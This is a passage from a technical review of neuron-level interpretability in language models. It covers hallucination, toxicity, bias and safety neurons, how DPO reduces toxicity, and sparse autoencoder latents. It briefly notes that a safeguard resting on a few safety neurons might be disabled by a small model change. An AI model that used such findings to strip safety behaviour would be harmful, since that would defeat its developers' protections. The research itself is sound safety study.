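| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
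| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They report a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compares zeroing the selected neurons with changing nothing. In Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is five questions out of 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected ones lowered it. Changes this large from random neurons suggest that the test is too noisy to detect such small effects.

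The pattern also doesn't fit neurons that promote hallucination, because doubling and zeroing both lowered accuracy in each model, which points to mild disruption. Zeroing might have made the models refuse more often, which would agree with Gao and colleagues' account. Refusals would count as wrong here, but the paper doesn't report them separately.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect. They selected neurons in a similar way for six kinds of task and scaled the neurons' activations in three models. Zeroing the activations changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1 points. They conclude that the neurons indicate hallucination without controlling it. But five of the six tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, so a less compliant model could not easily avoid a mistake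 by declining to answer. The null result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that the neurons affect compliance.

Vaddi and Vaddi's probes transferred poorly between tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task a probe was trained for and 0.563 on the others. Gao and colleagues and Cavus and colleagues both found useful transfer, but only between datasets of factual questions, whereas Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks included moral judgements, financial sentiment and vulnerable code. One of their probes, trained on code, scored 0.210 on moral judgements, far below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons signal errors in one field and correct answers in another. Since both tasks have two possible answers, a simpler explanation is that the probe learned which answer the model gave, and that the answer that was more often wrong differed between the tasks.

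### Four meanings of "localised"

Saying that a behaviour is localised in a set of neurons can mean that the set is sufficient to predict the behaviour, necessary for it, stable when the selection is repeated, or unique, meaning no other set would work. The hallucination neurons predict hallucination fairly well within factual question answering, and they are partly stable. Nobody has shown they are necessary, and the evidence suggests they aren't unique.

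These properties don't always occur together, even when an intervention works well. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

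Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This was more common when the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, so whether a set looks unique depends partly on how easily the answer changes. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found a more extreme case of the same problem, in which several different circuits each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly.

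How stable a selected set is also depends on what varies between selections. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) selected the most important 10% of neurons separately for each of 1,000 examples of a task. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were also selected for at least half of the others. Yet zeroing these recurring neurons harmed performance on their own task far more than zeroing the recurring neurons from another task. A set can therefore matter for a task while leaving out most of the neurons that matter for any particular example.

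Another of Yavuz's experiments suggests a test for the hallucination neurons. On questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital-city questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant, so the model depended on their usual level, and there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues tried the equivalent test, which would replace the hallucination neurons' activations during a false answer with their activations during true answers.

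## Toxicity, bias and refusal in individual neurons

Researchers have reported small sets of neurons for toxic language, social bias and the refusal of harmful requests, much as Gao and colleagues did for hallucination. A model can recognise each of these behaviours in text it reads and can also produce it, but a neuron whose input weights detect a behaviour need not have output weights that promote it. For example, one neuron could become active on insults and promote words of apology, while another could become active in any argument and promote insults. A probe trained on comments labelled for toxicity would pick the first neuron, and silencing it might make the model's output more toxic.

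### Expert units for toxicity

In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) first looked for units that detect toxic text. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments and tested every unit separately as a classifier. A unit's score for a comment was its highest value on any token, and its "expertise" was the AUROC of those scores for detecting toxic comments. Testing every unit this way amounts to an exhaustive search at k = 1. The units were the outputs of linear layers outside the attention blocks, before any nonlinearity, so they are not strictly neurons.

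In 2022, Suau and others used a similar ranking to make models write about a chosen concept, by fixing the top units at their typical values in text about that concept. Zeroing the same units did not remove a concept. In the 2024 experiments on MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, zeroing a few top units lowered toxicity slightly, but zeroing more than 2,000 raised both toxicity and perplexity. Halving the units' values worked much better, cutting toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3 and raising perplexity by 0.92. Halving random units raised perplexity and barely changed toxicity.

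Both approaches require a search for the right number of units in each model. To avoid this, Suau and colleagues multiplied each unit m with an AUROC above 0.5 by

$$\alpha_m = 1-2(\text{AUROC}_m-0.5)=2(1-\text{AUROC}_m).$$

A unit with an AUROC of 0.75 keeps half of its value, and one with 0.9 keeps a fifth. The table compares this damping with setting units to zero, using the number of zeroed units that works best for each model. Toxicity is the probability that a model writes at least one toxic continuation of a prompt in 25 attempts. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text.

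| Model | Toxicity: original | Zeroed | Damped | Perplexity: original | Zeroed | Damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
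| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

Damping reduced toxicity in every model by a factor of 1.3 to 2.2. Zeroing worked better in Llama 2 and Mistral, the two models with gated SwiGLU neurons, though Suau and colleagues did not establish why.

Perplexity understates the side effects. On TriviaQA, damping lowered Falcon-7B's score from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of that drop occurred because exact-match scoring rejected correct answers given in longer sentences, but a more lenient check still showed a drop of about 9 points. In Llama 2, zeroing lowered the TriviaQA score by 17 points and damping lowered it by 2.6.

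The method damps many "expert" units that have nothing to do with toxicity. An irrelevant unit is as likely to score just above 0.5 as just below it, and the method typically damps those above 0.5 by about 2% with a sample of this size. Even the strongest experts had an AUROC of only about 0.85 to 0.9.

The experiment also selected units for detecting toxic text but judged them by the text the model generated. In Falcon-7B, damping these units reduced toxicity by a factor of 3.3 on non-toxic prompts and 1.4 on toxic ones. The units therefore seem to affect what the model generates as well as how it processes toxic input, since damping should do little on harmless prompts if it only makes the model less sensitive to toxic ones. The difference between the two factors is less informative, because a model that is very likely to write something toxic can improve a lot and still do so at least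 once in 25 attempts.

### Toxic neurons and preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, separated detecting toxic text from producing it in GPT-2 medium. They first trained a dense probe on the final layer's residual stream, and it identified toxic comments with 94% accuracy. Of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons, they then selected the 128 whose output weights were closest in direction to the probe's weights. They compared these neurons' output weights with the model's vocabulary to see which words each neuron promotes. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words, and a neuron in layer 12 promotes words like "delusional" and "arrogant".

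Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's output vector from the final residual stream lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Both raised perplexity from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. But the researchers subtracted the vector at every token, whereas silencing the neuron would change the output only at tokens where it is active. The result is therefore better evidence of the direction's effect than of the neuron's.

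Lee and colleagues next trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to adjust a model to people's preferences. Each training example has a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right),$$

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one. With non-toxic text as the preferred option, training reduced the toxicity score to 0.208.

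The training hardly changed the weights; every weight vector, including the toxic neurons' output weights, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the toxic neurons were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the inputs that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that the training bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

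Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether lower activations in toxic neurons can explain why DPO reduces toxicity. They took the 256 neurons whose output weights best matched a toxicity probe and, in the original model, set their activations to the averages measured after DPO. If lower activations fully explained DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it did with DPO.

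| Model | Original | 256 toxic neurons changed | Probe direction subtracted | About half of all neurons changed | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.310 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.335 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.350 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 medium, the model Lee and colleagues had studied, but only 3% in Llama and Gemma and 16% in Mistral.

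To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction w changed:

$$\Delta_i=\left(a_i v_i-a_i' v_i'\right)\cdot\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

where a_i and v_i are the neuron's activation and output weights before training, and a_i′ and v_i′ are the same quantities afterwards. After training, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more. The reduction in toxicity was the small difference between these two large totals. Some neurons helped by becoming more active, because their output weights point away from toxicity. A search for toxic neurons to silence would never find these.

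The fifth column of the table shows the results of changing only the neurons that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, 239,460 of them in Llama. In GPT-2 and Mistral, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did, which makes sense because it left out the changes that worked in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues also adjusted 55% of neurons by just 1% each, in a direction determined by the output weights. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, but their continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the real text less well than they did after DPO.

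### Gender and other social biases

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied how GPT-2 associates professions with gender. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 93.

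Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a given part of the model. Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" but gave one unit the value it would have had for "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, the unit's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. They did this for 2,873 sentences with 169 professions. Changing a tiny fraction of the units together had as large an effect as changing all of them.

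These units were hidden-state dimensions, and most of the strongest were in the embedding layer and the first hidden layer. This makes the result less striking, because the intervention acts on the profession word, and in the earliest layers the model has done little except represent that word. Copying in values from "man" at that stage partly turns the profession word into "man", so the units may carry the meaning of gendered words rather than the stereotype about nurses.

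Gender bias may also depend on attention heads. In a separate test on sentences with pronouns, Vig and colleagues found that 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as all of them together. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) gives a reason to expect attention to matter. If the word that reveals gender is earlier in the sentence, only attention can bring that information to the position where the model predicts the next word, so a search limited to MLP neurons would miss this step.

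Probes for gender raise a similar difficulty, because "gender" can mean several things. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) treats them separately, using sparse probes to look for linguistic information and measuring social bias by the words that models associate with particular people and groups. A unit that predicts whether a Spanish noun is feminine is not evidence of prejudice, and neither is a neuron that predicts whether a named person is a woman. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing neurons of the second kind barely affected the model's answers.

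Newer studies look for stereotypes more directly. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, compared two ways of selecting neurons in three models, using text in English, Chinese, German and Filipino about seven kinds of bias. The first adapted Tang and colleagues' entropy score to find neurons that detect stereotypes, meaning those active mainly on stereotyped sentences. The second looked for neurons that promote stereotypes, using pairs of answers such as "Women" and "Men" for the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things". It scored each neuron by how much it widened the gap between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and the other answer.

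Gamboa and colleagues then zeroed each set and gave the models questions that did not contain enough information to answer. The right response was "unknown". The bias score was

$$s=(1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}}-1\right),$$

where n_biased counts stereotyped answers and n_not unknown counts all answers other than "unknown".

| Model | Original | Detecting neurons zeroed | Promoting neurons zeroed |
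|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

Selecting neurons by their effect on the answer worked better than the entropy method in all three models. The questions came from a different dataset than the one used to select the neurons, so the reduction does not simply follow from how the researchers chose them. The entropy method was also at a disadvantage because its neutral examples were Wikipedia sentences, so it could have picked neurons that respond to the informal style of the stereotyped sentences.

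However, a model can also get a low bias score by answering at random. It then chooses the stereotyped person half of the time and gets s = 0, the same score as a perfectly fair model. Llama's drop from 0.47 to 0.07 is therefore an improvement only to the extent that the model chose "unknown" more often.

In separate searches that selected 500 neurons for each kind of bias, the sets for gender, nationality and social class overlapped most with the others. This overlap is evidence against each prejudice having its own separate group of neurons.

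In *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue against suppressing bias neurons at all. They describe bias as spread over neurons that also have other functions, so suppressing those neurons can harm unrelated abilities. In their tests on common-sense and science questions, five of seven existing methods, including one that eliminates bias neurons, often caused substantial losses.

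Their alternative is to strengthen neurons that help a model recognise bias. They asked yes-or-no questions such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, scored neurons with Dai and colleagues' attribution method, and multiplied the activations of the highest-scoring ones. As few as 45 questions were enough. The method had the best average rank for reducing bias in three models and mostly preserved the models' scores on the other questions.

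The result doesn't establish that these neurons contain knowledge of bias. The expected answer was "yes" for two of the three types of question, so a neuron that simply promotes "yes" could score well on most of them. Asking the same questions with the expected answers reversed would help rule this out.

### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied safe responses to harmful requests, the most familiar being refusal, in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Each model was first trained to follow instructions, then trained with DPO on examples of harmless responses. The training could only rescale MLP activations and left the neurons' own weights unchanged, so each neuron could be compared before and after.

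For each neuron, Chen and colleagues measured how much DPO had changed its activation over the N tokens of the models' responses:

$$S_i=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(a_i^{\text{before}}(t)-a_i^{\text{after}}(t)\big)^2}.$$

They called the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons safety neurons. These made up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. To test these neurons, the researchers ran both versions of a model side by side. At every token, they copied the safety neurons' activations from the DPO version into the earlier one, which then generated the next token.

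They report that this recovered over 90% of DPO's safety performance. A separate model rated how harmful the responses were, with lower scores for safer ones. The last two columns below, calculated from these ratings, show how much of DPO's improvement the copied activations reproduced on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and HarmBench. The first three columns are for BeaverTails.

| Model | Before DPO | Activations copied | After DPO | Improvement recovered, BeaverTails | Improvement recovered, HarmBench |
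|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 71% |

For Gemma, "over 90%" holds only as a ratio of the final scores (12.6/13.6 = 93%), and the unmodified model was already at 60% by that measure. The improvement is still large in every case, and perplexity rose by at most 0.1.

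Copying the activations of 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. This is a weak control because Chen and colleagues chose the neurons that DPO changed most as the safety neurons. Random neurons have nearly the same activations in both versions of the model, so copying them changes very little.

The procedure also transfers a lot of information, since the DPO version processes the same request and passes 20,000 numbers per token to the earlier version. The results show that the selected neurons are enough to transmit much of what DPO added, but not that they are necessary or the only set that would work. The selection was very stable, with an overlap above 95% between training runs with different random seeds.

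Most of the safety neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained separate models to be more helpful and applied the same method, about 15,000 of the neurons they found were also safety neurons. Neurons for reasoning and information extraction overlapped much less, so the shared neurons are not just those that any training would change. Giving the shared neurons their activations from the safety-trained model made the helpful model safer but less helpful, and the reverse exchange made the safety-trained model more helpful but less safe. Chen and colleagues see this as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often accompanies safety training.

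The output weights of the top safety neurons don't promote words of refusal or warning. Recognisable patterns in the words they do promote included food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. A detector using the activations of 1,500 of these neurons at the end of a request could still predict whether the response would be harmful, with 79.4% accuracy on datasets it had not been trained on. How the neurons make responses safer remains unexplained.

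*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that read both images and text. A linear probe first narrows the search to about a thousand candidate neurons. The study then intervenes on these and keeps each one that affects the probability of a refusal more than a set of 300 control neurons does, with the controls drawn from the same layers in the same proportions. It also repeats the search, because backup neurons may take over from those it has already found.

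### Neurons or directions?

The main alternative to explaining these behaviours with a set of neurons is to explain them with a direction in the residual stream. Both explanations can be true, because every neuron adds a vector to the stream and so contributes along any given direction. The important question is whether a few neurons supply most of that contribution.

Yang and colleagues lowered the toxicity score of Llama 3.1 8B by 0.161 by subtracting a toxicity probe's direction, about 20 times the reduction they got from changing the 256 neurons best aligned with that direction. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they tuned the strength of the subtraction but only moved the neurons to their levels after DPO. Subtracting the direction also roughly doubled perplexity, while changing the neurons did not affect it. But the change that DPO itself made was spread over the whole network,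 and small adjustments to many neurons reproduced it.

A single direction may also be too simple to represent toxicity. In GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues extracted three directions from the toxic neurons' output weights, each associated with different toxic words. Most neurons did not align consistently with all three, and some pushed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. "Toxicity" covers swearing, insults and sexual content, so there is no strong reason to expect one direction to represent all of it. Arditi and colleagues (2024), however, argue that one direction is enough for refusal.

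The case for localisation is stronger for social bias, at least in Llama, where zeroing selected neurons removed most of the measured bias. In the other two models bias fell by 22% and 26%, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. The 20,000 safety neurons have no readable common function. They could be a mechanism, or they could be the places where a broad shift in the residual stream is largest. One could test this by adding the average shift that those neurons cause, without copying their activations token by token. If responses became just as safe, a direction in the residual stream would be the simpler explanation. Cavus and colleagues also propose that claims about safety neurons should pass the same uniqueness checks as claims about hallucination neurons.

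If safety training creates a safeguard that depends on a few neurons, a small change to the model may disable it. Yang and colleagues warn that a safeguard spread thinly across the network can also be fragile, because the model keeps its harmful abilities and small disruptions in many places might bring them back.

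## Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder latents

Under superposition, a layer has fewer neurons than features, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small network trained on another model's activations to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often test an SAE by running a sparse probe on these entries instead of on neurons.

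### Training an SAE

Let x be a vector of n activations, most often from the residual stream. The SAE computes

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The elements of f are the latents, and there are usually many times more of them than n. Each latent has its own column of W_dec, a direction that it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. Training minimises

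$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\|f\|_1,$$

so the SAE has to reproduce x accurately while keeping most latents at zero. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the largest latents. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels for its training.

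The pentagon of five features in two dimensions shows why superposition made SAEs attractive. Its five ReLU outputs are the latents of a perfect SAE with n = 2. Exactly one is active at a time, and multiplying it by its direction gives back the stored vector. If a language model's activations are also sums of a few directions from a very long list, an SAE might recover the list from the activations alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that a large enough SAE would find a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

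### Probing latents

If an SAE has a latent for French, a 1-sparse probe on the latents should find it and classify French text well. Leo Gao and others adapted sparse probing to evaluate SAEs in 2024. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) included it as one of eight measures in a benchmark run on more than 200 SAEs.

Their version has 35 yes-or-no tasks about people's professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts of at most 128 tokens. They average each latent's activation over the tokens of each text and select the k latents whose averages differ most between "yes" and "no" texts. They then train a logistic regression on those latents and measure its accuracy on the test texts. They test k = 1, 2 and 5 but focus on k = 1, because a single latent per concept is the easiest for a person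 to interpret.

In the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a probe on individual residual-stream coordinates scored 0.65, and every SAE scored clearly higher. This is a weak baseline, because there is little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful axes. The benchmark didn't include MLP neurons, so it doesn't show that latents are better than neurons. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, which makes it hard to tell good designs from bad ones. The original ReLU design did worse than the others on five of the eight measures, but its largest version had the best 1-sparse score when more than 200 latents were active per token.

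### Latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents are better inputs for a probe than the activations themselves. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain information that the activations lack. But if a concept has its own latent, a probe should need fewer examples to find it and be less likely to rely on something irrelevant.

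They collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They ran most experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B. All the probes read the last token of the text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between yes and no examples, from SAEs with up to a million latents. The ordinary probes were logistic regression and four other kinds of classifier, trained on the model's hidden state.

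Kantamneni and colleagues simulated having to choose a probe before seeing the test data. For each dataset, they picked the probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Reporting the best test score would have overstated the benefit of SAEs because there were so many probes to choose from. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also gave no average improvement when there were as few as two training examples, or when the share of positive examples ranged from 5% to 95%.

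They also tested training data with wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. Validation scores would be misleading in these conditions, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all, so it detects the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

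An apparent advantage for SAEs depended on the baseline. On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use each latent's maximum over the whole text. This raised the share of datasets on which it beat ordinary probes that used only the last token from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share dropped to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

These results count against using SAEs for classification, but they don't show whether SAE latents work better than neurons. The ordinary probes could use the entire hidden state, so they might also have outperformed probes limited to a few neurons.

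### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether a good probing score shows that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions. The first had a decoder (W_dec) fixed at random directions. The second could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had fixed random encoder weights (W_enc) and could learn only its decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

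The table shows accuracy on the SAEBench tasks at k = 5, where guessing scores 0.5. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are two recent SAE designs. The table gives the better result where the researchers tried two kinds of random weights.

| Model, layer and design | Fully trained | Decoder fixed | Decoder nearly fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
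| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | 0.843 | 0.790 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19, BatchTopK | 0.900 | 0.829 | 0.823 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19, JumpReLU | 0.900 | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.795 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16, BatchTopK | 0.874 | 0.779 | 0.848 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16, JumpReLU | 0.882 | 0.771 | 0.842 | 0.766 |

In each row, the best restricted SAE scores 3% to 8% lower than the trained one. These percentages understate the gap, because an SAE that had learned nothing would still score 0.5. The gap is 7% to 18% of the trained SAE's margin above 0.5.

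The "partly random" versions are also restricted in very different ways. A probe reads the latents, which the encoder produces, and two of the three versions had a trainable encoder. Even the nearly fixed decoder can change considerably. If w is its random starting direction and u is a feature direction at right angles to it, the decoder can move to 0.8w + 0.6u, whose cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The version with a fixed encoder is therefore the most relevant control for probing, and it kept 66% to 80% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing.

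That is still a lot for random weights. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the size of the dictionary, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any concept by chance. Another possibility is that information about language or topic is so widespread that almost any direction picks up some of it. In layer 12 of Gemma, the best single latent from 73,728 random ones scored about 0.64 with the BatchTopK design, roughly the same as the 0.65 that SAEBench reports for the model's 2,304 ordinary coordinates. If the number of candidates were the main cause, the random latents should have done much better. (The two tests may differ in their details.)

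A high probing score by itself is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. The margin over a matching random SAE is stronger evidence, just as a sparse probe's lead over random neurons is more informative than its raw accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three controls alongside any new SAE design, and they present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs.

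They also tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Each 100-dimensional vector was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without recovering most of the features that produced them.

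### Why one latent misses cases

A latent that clearly represents a concept can still miss some examples of it. One reason is feature splitting, in which a single latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word, which is easy to label correctly. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for words starting with "l" and with "L". Such a split shows up as a jump in a k-sparse probe's F1 score when k rises from 1 to 2. Splitting does little harm, since each latent still has a clear meaning.

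Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, a latent for words starting with "s" reached an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead and also represented the first letter. The researchers had used a dense probe to find a "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to it as the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction.

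The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t of length 1, and that the activation for the word "short" is s + t. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs both latents at 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the second latent instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, the SAE can switch the first one off and set the second to √2. This reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ with the same perfect reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. The SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one of them occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

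Absorption makes accuracy curves for latents harder to interpret. A 1-sparse probe for "starts with S" misses "short", and adding the "short" latent fixes only that word. If there are many such exceptions, accuracy will rise slowly with k even if the model itself represents "starts with S" as a single direction.

Changing the size of the SAE doesn't solve the problem. Larger SAEs tend to have more absorption, while smaller ones have more of what *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, it mixes correlated features into one latent to reduce its reconstruction error. Hedging became much rarer as SAEs grew but still occurred at 65,536 latents.

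Large SAEs can also merge features that a small SAE keeps apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent every combination, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, the SAE can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Thorpe's network with a neuron for every combination of colour and shape has the same arrangement. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke down a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The number of latents a concept needs therefore depends partly on the size of the SAE.

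### An agreement circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons and latents by their effect on the model's output instead of by probing. Their main task was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a circuit, meaning a set of units sufficient to reproduce the model's choice of verb form.

Let m(C) be the model's average preference for the correct verb form over the incorrect one when every unit outside the circuit C is fixed at its average activation. M is the full set of units, ∅ the empty set, and C̄ everything outside the circuit. The two scores are

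$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\bar C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it preserves the whole preference, and a completeness of 0, because fixing its units removes the preference. For example, if the preference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything fixed, those are the two baselines. If the preference is then 3.8 with only the circuit working and 0.4 with only the rest working, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.1.

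Arora and colleagues first chose units with integrated gradients, the method on which Dai and colleagues based their score for knowledge neurons. For each unit, they estimated how the preference would change as the unit's activation moved from its value on a sentence with the opposite grammatical number to its actual value. They ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested the circuits on 40 new pairs. This ranking gave the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP neurons and circuits of MLP-output coordinates. Earlier comparisons had used these coordinates to represent the model's own units, which made SAEs look far better than neurons.

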